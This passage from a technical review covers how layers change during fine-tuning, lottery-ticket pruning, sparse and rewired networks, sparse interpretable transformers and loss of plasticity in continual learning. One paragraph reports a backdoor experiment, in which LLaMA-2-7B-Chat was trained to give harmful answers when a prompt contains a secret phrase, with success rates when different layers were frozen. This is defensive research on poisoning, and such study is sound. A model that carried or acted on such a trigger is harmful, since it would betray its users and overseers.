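| Pythia-160M | parallel | predict the next token | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | SimCSE | 0.42 | −0.11 |

SimCSE trains a model to give two noisy versions of a sentence similar representations and different sentences dissimilar ones. This training produced almost no gradient in the early layers of these models. The rescaling enlarged these tiny updates to full size, so the early layers probably moved mostly at random. The slope may therefore have disappeared under SimCSE as a side effect of the control.

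Billa interprets a slope that remains under equal steps as a sign of structure in the model itself. The slope is weaker evidence of this than Billa suggests, because changes accumulate with depth. The activity after layer 12 reflects the updates to twelve layers, and if each adds an independent shift of the same size, the total is about 3.5 times as large as after layer 1. Accumulation does not always produce a slope, however, and Pythia-160M is a counterexample. The difference between block types also narrowed in larger models. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia had a slope of 0.27 under equal steps when it was trained to predict the next token. Billa notes that the models also differed in their original training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the blocks.

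### Predicting the important layers in advance

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the reset test to fine-tuning in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five models, already trained to follow instructions, on each of five datasets, then reset small groups of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning. The groups whose resetting raised the loss most were largely the same for every dataset. Each model's average rank correlation between datasets was between 0.61 and 0.87.

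These layers could also be identified before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used CKA to compare each layer's activity with that of its neighbours. Restoring the old weights later did the most harm where activity changed most from layer to layer, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97 across models and datasets. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the largest changes were between layers 8 and 14. Both measures average over neighbouring layers, so the correlations are based on fewer independent comparisons than the number of layers suggests. In the base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15, too weak to be useful.

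In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers with the largest shifts lowered the test loss almost as fast as training the whole model during the first few dozen steps, and faster than training only the five layers with the smallest shifts. The researchers also tried to train the model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The attack succeeded in 35 percent of cases when all layers could change, 18 percent when the five layers with the smallest shifts were frozen, and 9 percent when the five with the largest shifts were frozen.

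In Billa's models, the representation changed most near the output, while the layers that mattered in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat were mostly in the first half. Both patterns can occur in the same model, because an update in layer 10 also alters the activity of every layer above it, so we can't tell from the activity alone where the change began.

### Should the early layers stay frozen?

A common recommendation for fine-tuning is to freeze the early layers and train only the later ones. One reason is that early layers learn general features, as Jason Yosinski and colleagues found for image classifiers in 2014. Freezing also saves computation, since training doesn't need to propagate the error signal below the lowest trainable layer. Zhang and colleagues found that early layers were often critical in their reset experiments. This doesn't contradict the advice, because resetting a layer replaces its trained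 weights with random ones, while freezing it preserves them.

Billa tested the advice more directly by training only the last few layers of BERT-base and Mamba-130M, and adding more until the final loss came within 5 percent of full fine-tuning:

| Model and new objective | Layers that had to be trainable |
|---|---|
| BERT-base, decide whether one sentence follows another | last 1 of 12 |
| Mamba-130M, predict the next token | last 2 of 24 |
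| BERT-base, predict hidden words | last 6 of 12 |
| Either model, SimCSE | all |

Freezing most of the network did little harm in the first two cases. But SimCSE needed every layer to be trained, even though the change it had produced in BERT-base rose about twice as steeply towards the output as the change from predicting hidden words. So the depth at which the representation changed was a poor guide to which layers needed training. However, the criterion was very strict for SimCSE, because its loss was already close to zero and 5 percent of it was a tiny amount.

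In a related experiment, Billa added small trainable matrices, called adapters, either to the layers whose representations had changed most or to randomly chosen layers. Choosing the most-changed layers brought only modest gains. It gave a lower loss in five of six comparisons in Mamba, but the results for BERT-base were mixed. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all the layers usually worked better than either choice. Billa cites Yoonho Lee and colleagues, who found that the best layers to fine-tune depend on how the new data differ from the old.

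## Networks with connections removed, selected or rewired

Pruning sets individual weights to zero, so it tests which connections a network needs more precisely than resetting a layer, which changes thousands or millions of weights at once. A trained network can often lose 90 percent of its weights and stay as accurate, as long as it trains a little longer afterwards. But when researchers trained only the surviving connections from new random weights, the sparse networks usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. This difference led to experiments that separate which connections have an effect from how strong they are, since training normally changes both together.

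### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found sparse networks that learn well from the start. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20 percent of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Return the other weights to their saved starting values, and repeat from step 2.

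Seven rounds leave about 21 percent of the weights (0.8⁷), and fifteen rounds leave about 3.5 percent. The result is a mask, a table that marks each kept connection with a one and each removed connection with a zero.

Frankle and Carbin trained a network with two hidden layers and 266,000 weights on MNIST. Pruned to 21 percent of its weights, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 percent sooner than the full network. At 13.5 percent, its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and at 3.6 percent it still performed as well. Pruning helped small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 more, and they learned up to 3.5 times as fast and gained up to 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

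How far the network could be pruned depended on its starting weights. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights, the MNIST network fell below its original accuracy once only 21 percent of the connections remained. With the original starting weights, it did so only once 2.9 percent remained. They called the subnetworks with their original weights winning tickets, because their connections happened to start with suitable weights. These weights moved further during training than the others did, so they did not simply start near their final values.

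Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent in a full network mostly finds and trains such a subnetwork. On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets.

### Why larger networks need rewinding

The procedure failed on deeper networks that trained at their usual learning rates. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared the test accuracy of full and pruned networks:

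| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

In the two deeper networks, the original starting weights were no better than new ones. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced a solution called rewinding, which returns the weights to their values from early in training instead of the very start. The pruned ResNet-20 matched the full network when its weights were rewound to step 500 of 63,000. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the weights had to come from about 5 percent of the way through training.

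Frankle and colleagues studied these early steps by making two copies of a network at a chosen step and training them on different random batches. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Averaging the weights of two networks with low error can produce a network with high error. In the first of the small networks described earlier, swapping the two hidden units left every output unchanged. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions gives a network that outputs 1.5 for the input (0, 1), where both versions output 4.

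A network is stable if the error stays nearly flat along the line between the weights of two trained copies. The choice of random batches then no longer affects which region of weights training ends in. The deeper networks were unstable at the start, and the error between two copies rose to the level of random guessing. The full ResNet-20 became stable after 3 percent of training and the full ResNet-50 after 20 percent. The pruned networks became stable sooner, at nearly the same rewinding point where they began to match the full network's accuracy.

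Changing the learning rate had the same effect. When the researchers used a lower rate, or raised the rate gradually from zero, the pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were stable from the start and needed no rewinding. This makes it more likely that stability matters, although the learning rate also affects many other aspects of training.

In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) used a more stable training method and could return the weights of large networks all the way back to their initial values. Their experiments supported the idea that a ticket retrains to the same region of weights as the full network that produced it. This would explain why stability matters, because the mask was made for one particular solution and stops fitting if retraining leads to a different one. It would also mean that this procedure could not have found the ticket without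 first training the full network. Maene and colleagues therefore doubt how useful the lottery ticket hypothesis is.

### What the first 500 steps contribute

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, examined which part of the early weight changes a pruned network needs. ResNet-20 reaches an accuracy of 55 percent after 400 steps, compared with 91.5 percent at the end. The researchers took its weights at step 500, altered them in various ways, and trained pruned networks from there:

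| Weights at the start of retraining | Result |
|---|---|
| Sizes from step 500, signs from step 0 | part of the benefit remained |
| Signs from step 500, sizes from step 0 | no better than step 0 |
| Step 500, shuffled within each layer | no better than step 0 |
| Step 500, with small random noise | part of the benefit remained |

Shuffling preserves the distribution of weights in a layer, so the benefit must depend on which connection has which weight. Drawing random weights from a better distribution therefore can't replace the first 500 steps of training.

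The weak effect of the signs contradicts an earlier result from small networks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that pruned networks trained well from almost any starting weights that kept the original signs, even when every weight in a layer had the same size. The question is still open, and *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) argues that signs are enough.

Frankle and colleagues also tested what the network has to learn in this phase. They trained the full network on a different task and started pruning from the resulting weights. Predicting how far an image had been rotated, which requires no class labels, worked as well as the first 500 steps of normal training but took 32 times as long. Blurred images with correct labels also worked. Neither random labels nor rotation prediction on blurred images helped. In ResNet-20, the early weight changes therefore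 seem to reflect general properties of the images, which the network can learn without class labels.

### Choosing connections while the weights stay random

Zhou and colleagues compared setting pruned weights to zero with freezing them at their starting values. Setting them to zero worked better, except at very high levels of pruning. Their explanation is that the procedure prunes weights that end up near zero, and most of these have moved towards zero during training. Setting them to zero therefore continues a change that training had begun.

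If so, a mask should improve a network whose weights have not been trained at all. Zhou and colleagues took a mask from a trained MNIST network and applied it to the network's random starting weights. Accuracy rose from about 10 percent, the level of guessing, to nearly 40 percent. They then trained masks directly, by giving each connection a probability of being present and letting gradient descent adjust the probabilities. The weights stayed fixed. In the runs below, all random weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign:

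| Network | Best mask taken from a trained network | Trained mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They gave each connection a score and used only the connections with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch, the score s of a connection with weight w changes according to

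s ← s − α δ w a

where a is the activation of the sending unit, δ is the error signal at the receiving unit's summed input, and α is the learning rate. Suppose δ is 0.5, so that the loss falls if the receiving unit's input falls, and the connection contributes wa = −0.4. With α = 0.1, its score rises by 0.02. Connections that are currently switched off receive updates too, so they can return.

A randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that kept 30 percent of its connections, or 20.6 million, classified 73.3 percent of the ImageNet test images correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. But training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1 percent. When the random weights varied in size instead of having a constant size within each layer, accuracy was 68.0 percent.

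Wider networks did better, even with the same number of remaining connections. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the larger choice of subnetworks. This also explains why keeping 30 to 70 percent of the connections worked best, since there are 252 ways to keep five of ten connections but only ten ways to keep nine. *Slot Machines* (2021) increased the number of possible networks in another way, by choosing each connection's weight from several fixed random values. With eight values per connection, a six-layer convolutional network did better on CIFAR-10 than the same network with trained weights.

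The mask changes what each unit responds to, so the features these networks use to represent images are not purely random. Suppose a unit receives four neighbouring pixels with the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. If the mask keeps the first two, the unit responds to a difference in brightness between two neighbours, such as at the edge of an object. If it keeps the first and third, the unit responds to their combined brightness. The mask can also store a lot of information, since specifying which 30 percent of 69 million connections to keep takes about 61 million bits. The experiments therefore show that a network can form useful representations without changing the values of its weights, but it still has to learn which weights to use.

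### Training only the normalization layers

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, kept every weight of an image classifier at its random starting value and trained only the scales and shifts of its normalization layers, which multiply each feature by one number and add another. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3×3 window has 36,864 weights but only 128 scales and shifts.

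The scale can strengthen a random feature, reverse its sign or switch it off, while the shift determines how often the following ReLU is active. Neither can change the pattern that the unit's random weights match, so in the example with four pixels, the unit would still respond to the same combination of all four. A scale also affects all of a unit's outgoing connections equally, whereas a mask can treat each one differently.

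Even so, Frankle and colleagues found that these networks performed surprisingly well, partly by switching off about a third of their random features. Selecting and rescaling features is therefore enough for some learning. The effect accumulates with depth because each layer combines features that the layers below have already adjusted.

### Rewiring a network during training

Dynamic sparse training keeps a network sparse from the start but changes which connections it has during training. Sparse evolutionary training (SET) periodically removes the weights closest to zero and adds the same number of connections at random. RigL, the method introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (2019), instead adds connections where the gradient of the loss is largest. Missing connections also have gradients, because each gradient is the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending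 unit, and neither requires the connection to exist.

Consider a layer with three inputs, two units and three connections. The inputs have the activations 1, 2 and 1, and the units' error signals are 0.3 and −0.2. If RigL replaces one connection, the cycle looks like this:

| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to unit 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | none |
| Input 2 to unit 1 | missing | 0.6 | added with weight 0 |
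| Input 3 to unit 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | removed |
| Input 1 to unit 2 | missing | −0.2 | none |
| Input 2 to unit 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | none |
| Input 3 to unit 2 | missing | −0.2 | none |

The new connection has no effect at first. If the gradient stays at 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the next training step gives it a weight of −0.06. Unit 1 now responds to input 2 instead of input 3. SET would have chosen the new connection without using the gradients.

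RigL ordinarily replaces connections every 100 steps. It replaces 30 percent of them at first, lowers this share over time, and stops about three quarters of the way through training. Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery*, repeated the experiments independently and came within 0.1 percent of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10. They confirmed that RigL does better than earlier dynamic methods for the same amount of training. With longer training, it could match or exceed repeated pruning.

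*Rigging the Lottery* also reports that the networks RigL finds are not lottery tickets. A network given the final connections and the original starting weights does not train as well, so changing connections during training seems to help. This fits the evidence that a ticket's mask works only with suitable weights.

Some methods add whole units or layers. *CascadeML* (2019), a method for assigning several labels to one item, builds on the cascade networks of Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere. It typically starts with a network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs, and trains those connections. It then adds a hidden layer and trains only the weights leading into it. Finally, it freezes those weights and trains all the connections to the outputs, including those from the new layer. It keeps adding layers this way until the error is low enough or the network reaches its maximum depth.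 Each new layer can use the features of earlier layers but can't change them, so the representation gains new features without losing existing ones.

### Strong and weak connections in dense networks

Connectivity can become uneven even when nobody removes a connection. In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) measured how strongly each unit is connected to the layers on both sides. They defined a unit's connectivity, r, as its share of the total absolute weight entering its layer multiplied by its share of the total leaving that layer. If a layer has four equally connected units, each has an r of 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. If two of them have all the weight and share it equally, those two each have an r of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and the others have an r of 0.

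For networks that start with small, similar weights, the researchers derived an equation for the connectivity of unit j early in training. It simplifies to

drⱼ/dt ≈ rⱼ (cⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ√rᵢ)

where the sum covers all units in the layer and cⱼ is a growth rate that depends on the neighbouring layers. When each unit's incoming and outgoing shares are equal, the sum is a weighted average of the growth rates. A unit that grows faster than this average gains connectivity at the expense of the others, so equal connectivity is unstable. Strongly connected units also tend to connect to strong units in the next layer. Together they form channels that run from the input to the output. Later in training, the channels become alternately wider and narrower from one layer to the next.

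De Jong and colleagues found such channels in fully connected ReLU networks trained on four data sets, including handwritten digits, wine ratings and house prices. As the theory predicts, the channels did not form when the starting weights varied more widely. Some networks without channels still reached high accuracy, so channels are not necessary for learning.

The link to representations is only correlational. The number of units that responded to at least one input rose and fell from layer to layer with the width of the channel. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network may alternately expand and compress its representation of the data. They also found no channels in networks with accuracy below 20 percent, but this could mean that little had changed in those networks at all.

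### Transformers with most weights at zero

In an ordinary language model, each unit has thousands of connections, which makes it difficult to trace a computation through the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with most connections missing. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The matrices started dense, and the number of weights kept was gradually lowered to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. (A sparse update, by contrast, changes only a few weights and leaves the model dense.) They also limited the model's activations so that about one in four was non-zero.

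The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how separable their computations were, Gao and colleagues created 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was held at its average activity. In a sparse model, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely reduced the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient for the task.

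The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One hidden unit in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections do something else, even in the sparse model.

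Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

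Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both. But the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

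The circuits the researchers explained in detail were also favourable cases. They chose three that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse models can help explain dense ones by training a sparse model together with translators that convert its activity into that of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from a four-layer model.

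*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined single weights instead of circuits. It applied two complementary checks to weights in sparse models and in dense ones, including the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the dense models. Counting the zero weights would make the sparse models look even more interpretable, but a missing connection needs no explanation. Even in a sparse model, one weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on a single task may be incomplete.

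## Networks trained on one task after another

Most of the networks described so far learned only one task. A network that goes on to learn new tasks starts each one with the weights from the previous task, which can be a worse starting point than random weights. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to perform an old task when it learns a new one. A network can forget all its old tasks and still learn new ones as well as before.

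Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, define a network as having lost plasticity if it can't reduce its loss on a new objective as effectively as a randomly initialized network can.

### Two thousand pairs of classes

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned ImageNet into a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. For each task, a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers trained on 1,200 small images for 250 passes and was then tested on 200 others. The weights carried over from task to task, except those leading into the two output units, which the researchers set to zero before each new task. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy means that the network is learning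 less well.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint of the study, reports that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. A linear network, which connects the pixels directly to the outputs, scored about the same, so by then the deeper network's hidden layers gave it almost no advantage. The linear network's accuracy cannot decline in this experiment, because its only weights are the output weights, which are reset for each task. The deeper network's accuracy eventually fell below the linear network's at the learning rate that had worked best on the first two tasks, but ended slightly above it at lower rates.

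Dohare and colleagues found a similar decline in three other settings:

| Setting | What changed | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer ResNet | five more classes at a time | better than retraining from scratch up to 40 classes, 5 percent less accurate at 100 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | a new shuffling of the pixels for each of 800 tasks | accuracy rose at first, then fell steadily |
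| Simulated ant that learns to walk | friction of the floor, every 2 million steps | good until the first change, then worse and worse |

Forgetting does not explain the CIFAR-100 result, because the network continued to train on the old classes along with the new ones. The ant, however, forgot how to walk well and also lost the ability to relearn it. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which the agent's behaviour determines the data it receives, so the data change even if the environment does not. With constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, until it failed every attempt after 20 million steps.

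How suddenly the tasks change also affects how well a network learns later ones. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10 images, then replaced some of the labels and continued training. Replacing 1 percent at a time barely affected later learning, but replacing larger shares impaired it much more, even though the total number of replacements was the same. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier research assumed unrealistically abrupt changes. But Dohare and colleagues found that tiny networks lost plasticity even when their inputs changed slowly.

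### How a unit falls silent

In all these experiments, the learning algorithm stayed the same and only the weights differed from one task to the next. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the random starting weights that training destroys. One such property is that most units respond to at least some inputs. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input is called dead, and one that is almost never active is called dormant.

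A single training step can kill a unit. Suppose a ReLU unit has no bias and the incoming weights (0.4, 0.2). For the input (1, 0.5), its weighted sum is 0.5, so the unit is active. The gradient for each weight is

∂L/∂wⱼ = δ f′(sum) xⱼ

where δ is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's activation, and the slope f′ is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. If δ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the step subtracts (0.5, 0.25) and leaves the weights (−0.1, −0.05). The sum for the same input is now −0.125, and the unit outputs zero.

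Pixel values are never negative, so no image can make this unit active again, and its incoming weights stop receiving gradients. Its outgoing weights receive none either, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's activation, which is zero. Weight decay shrinks the weights without changing their sign, so it cannot reactivate the unit, but random noise in the weights can.

In the MNIST experiment, up to 25 percent of the units died over 800 tasks. With the Adam optimizer, the share quickly rose to about 60 percent. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) explain why Adam can be so destructive when the task suddenly changes. Adam's running average of squared gradients, which limits the size of each step, adapts much more slowly than its running average of the gradients. With Adam's standard settings, if a weight's gradient jumps from 0.001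 to 1 and stays there, the weight's steps grow to as much as 6.6 times their usual size. If both averages adapt at the same speed, the steps do not exceed their usual size. Dohare and colleagues made this change in the ant experiment, which reduced but did not prevent the loss of plasticity.

### Larger weights and fewer directions

The average size of the weights also grew from task to task. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate low enough for the steep directions is then too low for the flat ones, so training slows down.

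In networks with normalization layers, large weights slow learning in another way. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by that constant. If the weights double, the gradient halves, so each step of plain gradient descent is a quarter as large relative to the weights.

The third change was a fall in the effective rank of the hidden activity, which Dohare and colleagues measured on 2,000 images before each task. A low rank can make the next task harder to learn, because many units respond in nearly the same way and provide few distinct features to build on. It is not necessarily a problem for a task the network has already learned.

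### Replacing little-used units

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, combines ordinary training with a steady supply of new random units. It keeps a score for each hidden unit, which it updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σₖ |wₖ|

Here h is the unit's activation and the wₖ are its outgoing weights. A unit with activation 2 and outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 2 × (|0.5| + |−0.5|) = 2 to the average, while one with activation 0.1 and outgoing weights 3 and 1 contributes 0.1 × (|3| + |1|) = 0.4. The score of a dead unit shrinks towards zero.

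At long intervals, the method replaces the unit with the lowest score in each layer. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it initially adds nothing to the output. The outgoing weights can still learn, like the connections RigL adds with a weight of zero. A new unit's score starts at zero, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps.

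The researchers compared this method with several common ones on the shuffled MNIST images, including Shrink and Perturb, which combines weight decay with small random changes to all the weights, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

| Method | Dead units | Weights | Effective rank | Accuracy on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | increase | grow | falls | declines |
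| Weight decay | increase | stop growing | lower than in ordinary training | declines less |
| Shrink and Perturb | fewer, but still many | stop growing | lower than in ordinary training | hardly declines |
| Dropout | like ordinary training | like ordinary training | like ordinary training | declines more |
| Adam | about 60 percent | like ordinary training | drops early | declines severely |
| Continual backpropagation | almost none | stop growing | stays high | does not decline |

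Continual backpropagation also did best on the ImageNet pairs. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a network restarted from random weights. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher, so the main benefit of keeping the old weights was speed. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the loss of plasticity. For the ant, it had to be combined with a little weight decay. Weight decay alone prevented the decline only when it was so strong that the ant stopped improving while its walking was still mediocre.

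Dohare and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep adding random variation can maintain plasticity indefinitely. Their ImageNet results do not fully support this, because a network with ordinary weight decay and no added randomness kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Their other experiments give stronger evidence for added randomness.

### Cause and symptom

Continual backpropagation corrects all three structural changes together, so we can't tell from its success which of them caused the decline. Shrink and Perturb kept the network plastic even though its effective rank was lower than in ordinary training, so a low rank alone doesn't stop a network from learning. Dropout left all three measures about the same and still made the decline worse, so there must be another cause.

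In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested whether dead units, the size of the weights or the rank of the features could explain the loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning. None of them could explain it alone, and plasticity often fell in networks without dead or saturated units.

Experiments with language models have given similar results. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) counted the dormant units in models of several sizes at the end of each training cycle. More than 95 percent of the units in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80 percent in one layer of a 106-million-parameter model. But a 12-million-parameter model lost plasticity without such an increase in dormant units.

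A unit can also become less useful without going silent. Lyle and colleagues point out that a ReLU whose summed input is always positive passes that sum on unchanged. It still receives gradients but acts as a linear unit. If every unit became linear, the network could compute only what a linear network can.

In their clearest causal experiment, Lyle and colleagues first trained networks to output a random number for each MNIST image, with the same constant added to every number, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new targets, even though the task had not changed during the first phase. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to the hidden representation, in which one direction encodes the constant and dominates all the others. They varied only the constant, so it caused the later difficulty. Their explanation fits their measurements,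 but they did not test it by removing the dominant direction.

Weight size is also an ambiguous indicator of plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites a finding that plasticity does not consistently rise or fall with the size of the weights at the end of training. Weights need gradients to grow, and saturated units block gradients, so the weights of a badly damaged network may have stopped growing. In the paper's own experiments on the ImageNet pairs, effective rank ordered the training methods correctly by plasticity, while the spectral norm did so less consistently.

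A more recent proposal concerns the curvature of the loss rather than the network's units. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss at the start of that task has become flat in most directions, so gradient descent makes little progress. Because the flattening comes first, it could cause the failure, but an earlier change in the weights could also cause both.

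Lyle and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms can each cause a loss of plasticity, so preventing it requires addressing more than one. They had good results on many tasks with weight decay and layer normalization, which standardizes each layer's summed inputs separately for every example. Dohare and colleagues found instead that normalization made the decline worse, but they tested a different kind, which normalizes each unit over successive examples, and they did so without weight decay. Large weights reduce the gradients in normalized networks, so weight decay may be what makes normalization useful over many tasks.

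A network that can fit new data may still perform poorly on unseen data. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalization restored performance in training but did not reliably help in test conditions. Combining it with a method that acts on the weights, for example by pulling them towards their starting values, improved performance in both.

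### Weight decay and fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on only a few tasks, so a decline in its ability to learn over thousands of tasks may matter little to them. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and question answering in turn, and the later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. However, pretraining, the long first phase of training, can affect how well a model learns even a single new task.

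In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, common sense and refusing harmful requests. The common default is 0.1, but for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3.

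The model with the lowest loss on held-out text before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards. In the longer training runs, this loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but after fine-tuning the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the one trained with 0.1.

Han and colleagues examined how weight decay had changed the attention heads. For the product of each head's query and key matrices, they counted how many of the largest singular values make up 95 percent of the total. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved this number, while the default weight decay left the product close to full rank. The product of the value and output matrices stayed near full rank even at 1.0.

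Weight decay can lower the rank of a product of two matrices, for a known reason. For a direction to have strength s in the product, its strengths c and d in the two matrices must satisfy cd = s. The penalty, c² + d², is smallest when both are √s, and it then equals 2s. Reducing s from 0.1 to 0 therefore lowers the penalty by 0.2, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.9. In a single matrix, where the penalty is s², the same two reductions would lower it by only 0.01 and 0.19. Weight decay on a product thus pushes weak directions to zero. But this argument applies equally to the value and output matrices, so it does not explain why their rank hardly fell.

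Stronger weight decay also changed the models' representations. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles were generally more accurate at every layer. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is easier if the model already represents such distinctions clearly. They varied only the weight decay, so its effect on the fine-tuned models is causal, but they describe the roles of attention rank and representations as correlational because they could not change one while holding the other constant.

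Low rank accompanied better learning in the experiments of Han and colleagues, but worse learning in those of Dohare and colleagues. However, Han and colleagues measured the rank of weight matrices, while Dohare and colleagues measured the rank of hidden activity. They also tested plasticity differently. Han and colleagues compared pretrained models with one another after fine-tuning, rather than with networks that started from random weights, so a higher score could mean that a model began with more useful features, even if its weights were no easier to change.

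Stronger weight decay also has drawbacks. In the longer runs, a weight decay of 1.0 reduced average accuracy on five general benchmarks, measured before fine-tuning, from 61 to 56 percent, while 0.3 reduced it only to 60 percent. Models that learned the new tasks better sometimes also forgot more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

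## Language models during pretraining

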